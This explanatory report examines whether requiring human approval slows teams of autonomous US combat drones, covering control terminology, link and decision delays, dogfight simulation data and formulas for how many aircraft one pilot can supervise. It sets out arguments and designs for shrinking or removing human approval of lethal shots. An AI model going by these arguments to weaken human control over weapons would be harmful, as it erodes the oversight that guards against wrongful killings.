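# Whether a human in the loop weakens autonomous military aircraft

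## What a human in the loop does in a team of autonomous aircraft

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies itself and fights alongside crewed fighters. The term comes from the United States Air Force; manufacturers and journalists often say "loyal wingman". Operating crewed and uncrewed aircraft as one formation is called crewed-uncrewed teaming, or manned-unmanned teaming in older texts. Usually, a lead pilot in a crewed fighter assigns tasks to the uncrewed jets, and software aboard each jet determines how to fly. The uncrewed jets add missiles and sensors to the formation and take on risks that pilots would otherwise face.

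People disagree about whether a human in the loop helps or hinders a team of autonomous aircraft. Some of that disagreement is real, but some arises because people use the term for jobs as different as flying with a joystick, authorising a missile shot and simply watching a screen. The easiest way to tell these jobs apart is to follow one aircraft through a mission.

### From take-off to weapon release

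The American company Anduril builds one of the two US designs, the YFQ-44A (the Y marks a prototype). Together, the aircraft's test flights since October 2025 cover a whole mission.

The mission starts with a plan, which an operator loads into the aircraft. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026) describes how airmen did this with a ruggedised laptop at Edwards Air Force Base in California in April 2026. The laptop and two equipment cases were all the control gear they needed. They also used the laptop to tell the jet to taxi and take off, and software steered it through both.

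According to Anduril's account in the defence publication Janes, the aircraft follows its plan and adjusts its own controls and throttle while an operator monitors it. The operator can give it a new task at any time, and can work from the ground or from a fighter, as an F-22 pilot did in October 2026.

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired a live AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. According to an Anduril executive quoted in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), the aircraft took off, the company's Lattice software took in a target track (a running estimate of the target's position and heading), an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that the software did more, including seeking out the target and computing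 an intercept course, and that the person who gave the order to fire was on the ground. The target existed only as data, so the shot is better evidence that the aircraft can release a missile on command than that it can find a real enemy.

Between the order and the launch, software takes over again. General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes, described the aircraft as running the firing sequence by itself within limits that a pilot sets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which reports his remark, also promises that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously and that only a human operator decides on release. That promise is specific to the CCA programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy contains no general ban on autonomous release, although New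 Atlas attributes the promise to one.

Once the shooting is over, the operator presses a button and the aircraft flies home and lands.

### Piloting and tasking

Nobody flew the aircraft at any point in this mission. The drones most people have seen in the news, by contrast, are piloted remotely. A crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, the American drone used in Afghanistan and Iraq, through a satellite link, and the aircraft depends on an unbroken stream of commands.

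A person gives a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) a goal, and its software does the flying. This is called tasking. In *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (2022), Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, expected CCAs to navigate, manage their own sensors and carry out parts of a mission independently, while a nearby human led them much as a flight lead directs human wingmen.

Some familiar complaints about drones are about remote piloting. A one-second delay in the radio link can ruin a turning fight if someone is steering the aircraft through that link. The delay does much less harm if the link carries only an order to engage and the aircraft steers itself. The human can still delay a tasked aircraft, but only when it has to wait for an answer.

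### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much an aircraft has to wait.

- With a human in the loop, the aircraft may not take a given action, such as firing, until a person approves it.
- With a human on the loop, the aircraft acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With the human out of the loop, the aircraft acts by itself and nobody can intervene in time.

The scheme became common in debates about weapons through Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which sorted robotic weapons by whether they need a human command to use force, allow a human override, or do neither. The Pentagon has its own terms for much the same categories, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates "in the loop" with "semi-autonomous", "on the loop" with "human-supervised" and "out of the loop" with full autonomy. DiNapoli's law article *The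 End of the Loop* (2026) uses "in the loop" more loosely, to mean only some degree of direct human involvement, which would cover nearly everything a CCA does.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" make most sense when applied to one action at a time, rather than to the whole aircraft. Anduril describes the operator of its jet as "on the loop" but not in it, and the Air Force says that a human decides every weapon release. Both can be right, because the operator is on the loop for flying and in the loop for shooting.

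A single approval can also cover several targets. Under the Pentagon's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) gives certain "fire and forget" guided missiles as examples. Nobody steers such a missile after launch, but it counts as having a human in the loop because a person chose its target. By the same reasoning, a lead pilot who approves an attack on a specific group of four enemy fighters is in the loop for all four shots. One approval takes far less time than four, but it gives the pilot less chance to notice that the fourth aircraft is not an enemy fighter.

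A human's position in the loop can also exist only on paper. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons with a nominal supervisor as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to make a difference. The US advocacy group ARI wants a law that gives people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), ARI argues that with less time the operator can become a rubber stamp. It would let commanders waive the rule and would exempt urgent defensive systems, acknowledging that some situations don't allow five seconds.

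### Approving a shot and flying with the team

Two separate questions tend to run together here. One is whether a person must approve certain actions, firing above all. The other is whether a person must fly in a crewed aircraft within the team. The July test gives an easy way to pull them apart, since a human ordered the shot and no crewed fighter had to lead the jet. All four combinations are possible:

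| | A lead pilot flies with the team | Everyone stays on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| **A person must approve each shot** | A fighter pilot directs the CCAs and orders each missile | A ground operator orders each missile, as in July 2026 |
| **Software may fire without approval** | The lead pilot assigns an area and the CCAs choose targets in it | The CCAs leave with a plan and fight by themselves |

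Where the human sits is a separate question from whether software should fire without human approval. If a fighter cockpit is a bad place from which to manage several jets, that is a reason to move the manager, perhaps to the ground or to a larger aircraft, but not a reason to let software fire on its own. Likewise, the principle that a human must authorise killing does not determine where that human sits.

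The arrangement can also change during a flight. Penney distinguishes CCAs tethered to one flight lead from untethered ones that support a whole mission, and quotes an Air Force adviser who imagined one unit launching the aircraft and another taking command later. She also wants people to be able to tighten or loosen their control as combat changes. Different cells of the table could therefore describe the same mission at different times.

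### Where the programmes stand

In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two designs into production, Anduril's FQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance, before choosing the software that would fly them. Much of this dispute depends on that software. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that six companies won places in a pool of software suppliers, that three began competing immediately, and that the Air Force plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027.

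In June the Air Force spoke of having more than 150 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) by the end of the decade. The goal has since grown to at least 500 by 2032, within an eventual fleet of about 1,000 (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The Air Force puts the price of each at a third of an F-35A's, or about $28 million if the crewed jet costs around $83 million. Testing has had setbacks, including a crash in the California desert that grounded the General Atomics aircraft for a month in the spring. In November that design also fired its first missile, from an internal weapons bay (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The first CCAs should enter service around the end of the decade.

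Other countries are doing comparable work. An Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120 missile in December 2025, and Turkey has made a similar test shot with its Kızılelma. China paraded four new stealthy uncrewed designs in Beijing in September 2025. It also has a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, and analysts expect the person in the back seat to manage uncrewed aircraft. In Britain, BAE Systems has proposed making its Tempest fighter able to fly with or without a crew.

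### What each side claims

The critics' case comes down to four claims.

A human in the loop adds delay. The person takes time to understand the situation and choose what to do (decision delay), and the control system and radio link add more (latency). An opponent whose aircraft need no human approval could shoot first.

One person can follow only so many aircraft before some have to wait for orders. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that the service could overwhelm people with data once it connects everything. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports him as saying that the choices put to a pilot have to become largely intuitive.

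Orders and approvals travel over a radio connection, the datalink, which an enemy can jam, spoof or use to locate the aircraft. Penney says that CCAs must be able to continue their missions when the link fails, while the Air Force says that an operator keeps command of the aircraft at all times. These claims are hard to reconcile once the link is down, because the jet could then fire a new shot only without an operator's approval, which would leave the human out of the loop.

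A lead pilot has to fly close enough to the fight to direct it, in an expensive aircraft that the enemy has good reason to attack first. Losing that aircraft may kill the pilot and leave the other jets without direction. The US Air Force officer Michael Byrnes argued for air combat without pilots as early as 2014.

Moving the person to the ground would remove only the last of these problems, the one about the cockpit. The other three would remain, and the datalink problem might get worse because the signal would usually have farther to travel.

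Defenders make three claims in reply.

**Judgement under uncertainty.** People cope better with situations that nobody planned for. Penney expects human intuition and thinking across fields to remain essential, and wants CCAs to take over routine work so that pilots have attention left for surprises. He is partly hoping that the work will divide this way, and Cropsey's warning suggests that the opposite could happen.

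**Correction of errors.** Software makes mistakes, and a person who has to approve an attack can catch some of them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models partly because he considers today's most advanced AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon, so his judgement applies only indirectly to the software in a CCA. The case for a human in the loop also depends on the person being good at spotting the software's mistakes.

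**Accountability.** If a person decides on an attack, there is someone to answer for it. According to the summary in Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity report*, Human Rights Watch argued that the law loses some of its power to deter when it is difficult to hold anyone responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Unlike the other claims on either list, this one could be true even if the human made the team worse at fighting in every respect.

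### What counts as performance

Whether a human weakens the team depends on how you measure its performance. Suppose one team waits for a human's approval and shoots down eight of ten enemy aircraft, while another fires at once and shoots down nine but also an airliner. The second team shot down more enemy aircraft, but hardly any government would choose it.

Losses are also hard to interpret. Penney suggests using CCAs as "missile sinks" that absorb enemy fire. A formation that fights this way may lose more aircraft than one of only crewed fighters and still bring every pilot home. It may also come out ahead on cost if each lost jet costs a third as much as an F-35A and the enemy has used missiles on it.

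Whether human approval slows the team enough to matter depends on the timescale. Penney notes that the flight from Guam to Taiwan takes four hours, so taking ten seconds to approve a shot barely affects how many missions an air force can fly in a day. But within visual range, where pilots have only seconds to act, the same delay could decide who survives.

Wrongful attacks are the hardest to count, because they can occur only when someone who should not be attacked is present. The Mojave shot had one simulated target and took place on a closed range. In a trial like that, an approval step can only add delay, since there is no airliner or friendly aircraft that the person could save from attack.

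## How much time a human decision costs in air combat

In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then the civilian head of the US Air Force, told a defence conference, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he accepted that people could supervise the software, but thought that anyone who tried to intervene would lose. His objection therefore also applies to a person on the loop who stops an attack, since that is a form of intervention.

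Kendall's reason was that a person takes longer than software to do the same thing.

### Where the time goes

Suppose an uncrewed jet needs a person's approval before it can shoot at an enemy fighter. Five steps take up time before the missile leaves:

1. The jet's sensors detect the enemy and its software identifies it.
2. The datalink carries this information to the person.
3. The person makes sense of the situation and decides.
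4. The datalink carries the answer back.
5. The jet carries out the order.

A jet that needs no approval still has to sense and to shoot. The human therefore adds only the middle three steps, minus whatever time the software would have needed to decide alone:

*Cost of approval = transmission to the person + decision delay + transmission back − the software's own decision time*

Transmission time depends mostly on where the person sits. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022; C2 stands for command and control) puts the one-way delay at 0.25 to 1 second when a ground crew controls an aircraft by satellite from far away. Engineers can't remove all of this delay, because many communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up and a radio signal needs about a quarter of a second to get there and back. If the person is a lead pilot 50 kilometres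 from the jet, the signal arrives in less than a thousandth of a second, although encrypting and processing it takes longer.

The decision usually takes longer than the transmissions. If a pilot needs ten seconds to look at the information and answer, the slowest link in Thirtyacre's range brings the total to twelve. Moving the pilot closer to the jet would save at most two of those seconds.

Military writers usually discuss decision time using an idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot. In the 1970s, he described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of what you see, using your knowledge and past experience. Boyd thought the pilot who got through the cycle faster would win. The slower pilot keeps responding to a situation that the faster one has already changed.

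In Boyd's terms, a slow link delays observing and acting, and a slow person delays orienting and deciding. Either delay can make an order out of date. If the enemy turns while the lead pilot is thinking, the pilot may approve a shot that the jet can no longer take.

### What a slow link does to a dogfight

Thirtyacre, a retired US Air Force colonel, measured the effect of link delay on fighter pilots. In a virtual-reality simulator, 29 pilots each flew 12 one-on-one dogfights, 348 in total. Half the fights began with the aircraft 3.5 nautical miles apart, flying straight at each other at 450 knots. The other half began with them side by side at 250 knots.

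In each fight the simulator delayed the pilot's control inputs by one of six amounts, from zero to 1.25 seconds. Thirtyacre varied the order of the delays and didn't tell the pilots which one they had. Their opponent, a computer-controlled aircraft on its "expert" setting, tried to shoot them with its gun throughout.

He then scored each pilot's position near the end of the fight. A score of 1 means the pilot is directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, which is the best place to shoot from. A score of −1 means the pilot is directly in front of the opponent, and 0 means neither has the advantage.

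The experiment first appeared in Thirtyacre's (2021) dissertation, *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency*. The average scores below leave out one pilot, who lost sight of the opponent in several fights and sometimes hit the ground.

| Delay in seconds | Fast fights, head-on start | Slow fights, side-by-side start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.539 | 0.659 |
| 0.25 | 0.491 | 0.616 |
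| 0.50 | 0.387 | 0.568 |
| 0.75 | 0.314 | 0.453 |
| 1.00 | 0.342 | 0.308 |
| 1.25 | 0.133 | 0.189 |

With a delay of 1.25 seconds, pilots lost 0.406 points in the fast fights and 0.470 in the slow ones. A delay of a quarter of a second made no statistically significant difference in either, and pilots often didn't notice it. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots struggled to control the aircraft at all and often flew into the ground.

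Scores in the slow fights fell with each increase in delay. In the fast fights they levelled off, with no significant difference among the three delays from 0.5 to 1 second. Thirtyacre thinks this is because pilots in the fast fights could settle into one long turn and adjust only how tightly they turned. In the slow fights they had to keep rolling the aircraft in new directions, and with a delay they kept rolling too far or not far enough.

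The average pilot still had the better position at every delay, but Thirtyacre had given the pilots a better aircraft because he assumed an uncrewed fighter could outmanoeuvre a crewed one. Their aircraft pulled up to 11 g (eleven times the force of gravity), while the opponent never exceeded 7.3 g. He therefore warns against reading the scores as chances of winning and asks readers to look at how much each delay lowered the score. He didn't run any fights between equal aircraft and pilots, but he extrapolates that the score would be near zero without delay and about −0.406 with a delay of 1.25 seconds in a fast fight, which would probably mean losing.

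Skill also made a large difference. One pilot averaged 0.668 with the longest delay, which is better than the average pilot managed with none.

The main limit on applying these results to CCAs is that Thirtyacre tested remote hand-flying. Every stick movement his pilots made arrived late, and so did their corrections of the resulting errors. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Communication Loss* (2025) also found, in simulation, that remotely piloted flight deteriorates drastically when delay or an unreliable link erodes the aircraft's stability margin. A CCA steers itself, so the link would delay only the order to attack.

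Thirtyacre also concludes that a slow link has much the same effect as a slow decision, and that the two together are worse. This seems plausible, but he varied only the link delay, not the decision time. His results are good evidence that nobody should steer a dogfight over a slow satellite link, but they don't show how many fights a team would lose by waiting for approval. He advises designers to automate speed control and help the pilot with rolling, and a CCA already goes further than that.

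### The same ten seconds at two distances

In the fast fights described earlier, two jets start 3.5 nautical miles apart and fly at each other at 450 knots each. They close at 900 knots, or about 463 metres a second, and pass each other after 14 seconds. If a person takes ten seconds to approve a shot, about 71% of that time is gone.

Human approval of each shot gets harder once the jets have passed each other and started turning. In Thirtyacre's simulator, the pilots' aircraft turned at about 24 degrees a second, fast enough to complete a circle in 15 seconds. Such an aircraft turns two-thirds of a circle during a ten-second approval, so the shot is probably gone by the time the answer arrives. Approving every shot separately makes little sense at this range, even with a perfect communications link.

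If the jets are 40 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,000 knots, they will meet in 144 seconds. The same approval takes about 7% of that time.

These percentages are based on the time until the jets meet, but the real deadline is earlier because missiles can be fired before then. Suppose each side can fire effectively from 25 nautical miles. At a closing speed of 1,000 knots, the jets take 54 seconds to go from 40 miles apart to 25. A lead pilot who receives the request at 40 miles can take ten seconds to decide and still answer 44 seconds before the jet could shoot, so the approval does not delay the shot.

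But if the team identifies the enemy only at 25 miles, the same ten seconds could let the enemy fire first. The two sides would also be almost three miles closer together by the time the team fired its first missile. A stealthy opponent, or one that is hard to tell from a friendly aircraft, could easily get within 25 miles before the team identified it.

Kendall's warning is therefore most convincing for dogfights and for enemies that the team finds late. Thirtyacre expects advanced weapons to make the classic dogfight a rare last resort. If so, a lot of air combat would leave time for a ten-second approval, as long as the lead pilot isn't busy with requests from several other jets.

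### What SESU found about interruptions

People who want less human involvement often cite System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), a US military programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran with the Army. DARPA's *SESU* describes the aim as helping a unit of about 200 to 300 soldiers to disrupt a much larger enemy. In the simulations, soldiers fought land battles alongside swarms of drones and ground robots, and there were no dogfights.

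Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* reports the result people usually repeat, that human interruptions slowed units enough for them to lose to units with less human involvement. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* gives a more cautious, first-hand account. Its reporter heard an expert from the programme speak at an Army conference in October 2020, on condition that he didn't name the speakers.

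The expert said that the software could run the swarms, but that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". He called the wait for a person to look at a picture of the target and press a button "an eternity at machine speed", and predicted that an army that slowed its AI to human speed would lose. But Breaking Defense doesn't report a win-loss record, how often people intervened, or how long they took. SESU therefore provides a finding about how people behaved and a warning about what might follow, but it doesn't measure how many battles would be lost because of an approval step.

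The simulation also favoured the software. Breaking Defense explains that AI could handle these tasks in a radically simplified simulation but not yet in the real world. If software rarely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank because the simulation contains few confusing objects, a person checking its targets will mostly waste time.

Two of the details are still useful for aircraft. First, a request for approval can contain much more data than the answer, because the person needs at least one clear picture of the target and often video. Sending this takes a fast, steady connection, which an enemy will try to jam. Second, people interrupted the swarms even though the designers wanted them to run on their own after receiving a mission. If lead pilots do the same, a CCA that officially needs no approval could still spend much of a fight waiting for people.

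None of this shows whether the interruptions were mistakes, and an interruption that stops a bad attack is worth some delay. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kendall proposed a way to find out, using intensive simulation to record what operators decide and whether their interventions were necessary. He also made his earlier position conditional, saying that software should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person and the military is confident that it does, a condition that speed alone wouldn't meet.

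### Making the decision earlier

General David Allvin, who led the Air Force's uniformed staff when Kendall was secretary, also wanted faster decisions. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower* reports that he preferred teams of people and machines to a force of drones that choose their own targets. He wanted algorithms to combine and sort the data so that people could decide sooner.

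This shortens the decision, but a team can also move it to a quieter moment. A lead pilot could approve a particular target before it comes into range, any enemy fighter in a given area, or any target that meets certain conditions. Alternatively, the jet could announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless the pilot vetoes it. All of these save time, but each can miss something that changes late:

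| Arrangement | Human delay left once the jet can shoot | Late change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each shot when it becomes possible | The whole approval, ten seconds in the example | A change after the pilot has answered |
| Approve a particular target early | None, if the answer arrives in time | The target turns for home, or the software starts tracking a different aircraft |
| Approve an area for a set period | None | An airliner or friendly aircraft enters the area |
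| Approve conditions for attack | None | A case that meets the conditions but that nobody foresaw |
| Attack unless the pilot vetoes | The veto period | A danger that the pilot notices too late |

Of the alternatives to approving each shot, approving a particular target changes the least. In the example above, the pilot approves the target at about 37 nautical miles and the jet fires at 25, about 44 seconds later. In that time the pilot can keep watching and cancel the attack if something changes, provided the link works and the pilot is paying enough attention to notice.

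Approving an area saves more time, because it covers enemies that nobody has detected yet. It also leaves more time for the situation to change. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers 75 nautical miles in ten minutes. If a pilot approves attacks in an area for ten minutes, an airliner that was well outside it at the start could be in the middle of it before the approval expires. The pilot's decision was sensible for the aircraft there at the time, but the software alone would judge whether to attack the airliner.

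Setting conditions for firing in advance helps most when seconds matter. A pilot might authorise the jets to shoot back at any aircraft that fires at the team, so that they don't need permission while a missile is on its way. But if a friendly fighter fires at an enemy flying close to the team, the missile may appear to be heading for one of the team's jets, and the software could classify the friendly fighter as having fired at the team.

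If the pilot approves an area or a set of conditions and the software picks the targets, the pilot is at most on the loop for each shot, rather than in it. The Air Force would then have to explain how this fits with its promise that only a human operator decides on weapon release.

### Acting unless someone objects

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, compare human approval with human veto for weapons that leave very little time, such as hypersonic missiles. Under "management by consent", the system waits for approval, while under "management by exception", it goes ahead unless someone objects. They recommend consent because it keeps the operator involved, except when there is almost no time. Their article is a proposal and contains no measurements of how much time either method saves or how many errors people catch.

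A veto takes less time than an approval only if the veto period is shorter than the time a person would need to approve. In the 14-second head-on fight, a five-second veto period uses about 36% of the time, half of what a ten-second approval would use. If each transmission takes one second, as on the slowest link in Thirtyacre's range, the two transmissions leave the pilot three of those five seconds to understand the situation and decide. A two-second period would leave no time, so the pilot could not object in practice.

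The two methods also have different results when the pilot is too busy to answer or the link fails. A jet that needs approval holds its fire, and one that gives the pilot only a veto shoots. Holding fire could lead to the loss of a friendly aircraft, while shooting could kill someone the pilot would have spared. Which is worse depends on who else is in the sky. A veto is easier to defend over empty ocean during a large battle than near a busy airline route.

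Cowen and Williams suggest varying the degree of autonomy with the time available. A CCA team could require human approval for distant targets, switch to a human veto as the enemy gets closer, and let the jets defend themselves without approval in a dogfight. They worry about automation that works well until it suddenly fails. Their example is an uncrewed boat that runs its engine harder to keep its speed when seaweed is wrapped around the propeller. Unless the software reports that it is compensating, the supervisor may learn of the problem only when the boat breaks down. A lead pilot who has just handed over more control needs the same kind of warning, for example when a jet's identification of a target is becoming less certain.

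Teams may also keep reducing the human's role until little of it is left. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, predicted in response to the SESU work that partial oversight will "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". Smithsonian magazine reports his remark and a historical comparison from the strategist Peter Singer. The United States opposed Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, then adopted the practice against Japan after Pearl Harbor. The human's veto could disappear even more quietly, because a commander can cut the veto period from five seconds to two by changing a setting, and two seconds would be too short for a veto to arrive over a slow enough satellite link.

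## How many autonomous aircraft one pilot can direct

When a jet finds a target 40 nautical miles away, a ten-second approval doesn't delay its shot if the lead pilot has only one request to answer. If six jets each find a target at that distance and ask to shoot at once, the pilot has the same 54 seconds as in the earlier example before the jets come within missile range. That is enough time to answer five requests, so the sixth jet gets its answer six seconds late.

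Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can direct before some of them wait unattended, and they have a simple formula for it.

### The fan-out formula

The formula uses neglect time (NT), which is how long an aircraft performs acceptably without human attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person takes to deal with it when it needs attention.

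*Fan-out = NT/IT + 1*

Suppose a CCA can operate for 60 seconds without the pilot's attention and each interaction takes 10 seconds. The fan-out is 60/10 + 1, or 7. After attending to one CCA, the pilot has 60 seconds for the other six before the first needs attention again. With an eighth, every CCA would wait 10 seconds in each round.

The idea comes from robotics research at Brigham Young University. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy and fan-out to help measure how much attention the robot demands. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used a similar idea to work out when better software or a better interface gives an operator enough free time to manage more robots.

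Neglect time depends on what the aircraft is doing, so a CCA's fan-out does too. On the way to a patrol area, a jet might need ten seconds of attention every half hour, which gives a fan-out of 181. In a fight, it might need a decision after 20 seconds, which lowers the fan-out to 3.

Requiring approval for every shot also limits neglect time, because a jet needs the pilot each time it has a target, however good its software is. If each jet has a new request 30 seconds after its last one was answered, a pilot who takes ten seconds per request can handle at most four jets. Approving a group of targets, or an area, raises the limit but carries the risks described in the previous section.

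People can also shorten neglect time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first tried to measure it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots early to keep them out of trouble, and gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with harder ones. The soldiers who kept interrupting their swarms in the SESU simulations may have had similar reasons. If a lead pilot checks on a jet every 20 seconds when it could fly unattended for 60, the fan-out is 3 rather than 7.

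Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), the time a robot spends doing useful work after receiving a command. Their formula is *fan-out = AT/IT*. It gives the same answer as the original formula if the robot keeps working while the person deals with it. In the example, activity time is then 70 seconds and the fan-out is still 7. If the jet does nothing useful during the ten seconds the pilot spends dealing with it, activity time is 60 seconds and the fan-out drops to 6.

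### Adding the time that aircraft wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that a jet doesn't always get help as soon as it needs it. They added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

*Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1*

With ten seconds of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from 7 to 4, because 60/(10 + 10) + 1 = 4.

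A jet may wait because the pilot is busy with another one. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so problems form a queue. A jet may also wait because the pilot hasn't noticed that it needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell call a loss of situation awareness. They say this delay can last from seconds to minutes, and that either boredom or overload can cause it.

In a simulation used to measure the effect of waiting, one person supervised four highly autonomous drones attacking air defences. The drones started with assigned routes and targets. The operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened, and sometimes armed and fired the weapons by hand. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can direct, by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because the operator failed to notice problems.

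Under management by exception, the operator has only a veto. This should remove most of the waiting for the operator's decisions, but the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control (the fan-out) was still 36% lower than it would have been with no waiting, because the operator still had to notice when something was wrong. Giving the pilot a veto instead of an approval may therefore let one person supervise more jets, but there will still be a limit as long as the Air Force expects someone to catch the software's mistakes, because looking for them takes time.

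In the example, a 67% cut would reduce seven jets to two, and a 36% cut would reduce them to four. These percentages come from one simulation and may not apply to CCAs. Cummings and Mitchell also warn that even the formula with waiting time gives an upper limit, not a prediction, of how many vehicles someone could control.

Another reason to stay below the limit is that several studies found operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, a pilot is busy 100% of the time when directing seven jets, 71% with five, and 57% with four.

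### When several aircraft need help at once

The formula uses averages, which are least useful in an emergency. In the example, a pilot can manage seven jets that need help at different times. But if an enemy formation attacks and all seven need help at once, the last jet waits a minute for the pilot. With four jets, the last one waits 30 seconds, which is still too long if a missile will arrive in 15.

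Simultaneous emergencies are likely in air combat because the jets in a team face the same enemy. A jamming attack or a volley of missiles can affect all of them at once. If an air force chose its team size based on the average workload, its pilots would cope well for most of the mission but fall behind during these emergencies. The jets therefore need to be able to defend themselves without waiting for the pilot, whatever the rules for attacking.

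The pilot can help the most urgent jet first, but identifying it also takes time. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots, and remembering takes longer when their situations are more varied. Interaction time therefore probably grows with the size of the team, although the formula treats it as fixed. If it rises from 10 seconds to 15, the fan-out in the example falls from 7 to 5, before counting any waiting time.

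The formula also treats the vehicles as identical and independent of one another. In a CCA team, one jet might use its radar to find a target for another jet's missile. If the enemy shoots down the first jet, the pilot has to find a new role for the second, even though nothing is wrong with it.

The formula describes someone who only supervises, but a lead pilot is also flying a fighter and may be under fire. If flying and fighting take half the pilot's time, only 35 seconds of each 70-second round remain for the CCAs, enough for three jets instead of seven. The half is an assumption, and the true share probably changes from minute to minute. It would be highest in a close fight, when the CCAs are also likely to need the most help.

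### What people have managed in experiments

Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one operator controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft. The number varies even more in recent experiments, mainly because the vehicles and tasks are so different.

*Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, reviews several studies of people directing only a few vehicles. In target tracking, people did better with two vehicles but found three or more difficult to manage. In another study, operators directing four vehicles on a simulated reconnaissance mission had a workload above the acceptable limit for most of the mission, even though the setting was benign. Their performance suffered particularly when they had to communicate. Operators in other research neglected their drones when they were busy with an unrelated task, which is worrying for pilots who also have to fly a fighter.

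Rebensky and colleagues' own experiment also used a simulated reconnaissance mission with several drones. They analysed results from 41 participants, each of whom worked at four levels of autonomy: doing everything manually, receiving advice, approving the drones' decisions and being able to veto them. They varied the autonomy rather than the number of drones because they think the field has paid too much attention to team size and too little to how people and machines work together. Earlier research had suggested that more autonomy wouldn't always be better. In one study, performance improved most when the drones asked for consent. Manual control didn't reduce the operators' workload, while the most automated version left them too uninvolved to know what was happening.

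Delivery drones are at the other end of the range. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pilots struggle when they supervise more of them. The researchers, from Oregon State University, worked with the delivery company Wing and used its flight simulator. Six pilots each did two one-hour sessions, one with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air and one with 80 to 100. In both sessions, crewed aircraft came close to the drones and the weather turned bad.

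The researchers estimated the pilots' workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements and other signals. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the sessions and generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots also understood what was happening well throughout. Adams and colleagues conclude that this debunks the theory that pilots perform worse with more drones.

Six people are too few to support that conclusion, since such a small study can easily miss a real difference. All six also did the session with more drones second, so practice may have made up for some of the extra work. But the main result is believable, and it doesn't contradict the fan-out formula. Wing's drones handle most unexpected events without help, so their neglect time is very long. When the weather turns bad, the pilot can pause the whole operation, which takes no longer for 100 drones than for 30.

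The Wing study is good evidence that the number of aircraft isn't what matters most, but it doesn't show how many CCAs a fighter pilot could direct in combat. Delivery drones have safe responses to most problems, whereas a CCA that turns back or circles somewhere safe gives up its part of the attack, and the lead pilot can't pause the battle. Delivery drones also don't face an enemy trying to deceive them or create situations their designers didn't foresee.

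In DARPA's OFFSET trials, one person supervised more than 100 robots. Giving 100 robots ten seconds of attention each would take almost 17 minutes. One person can supervise that many only if most of them need no individual attention for long periods, or if one order covers many of them.

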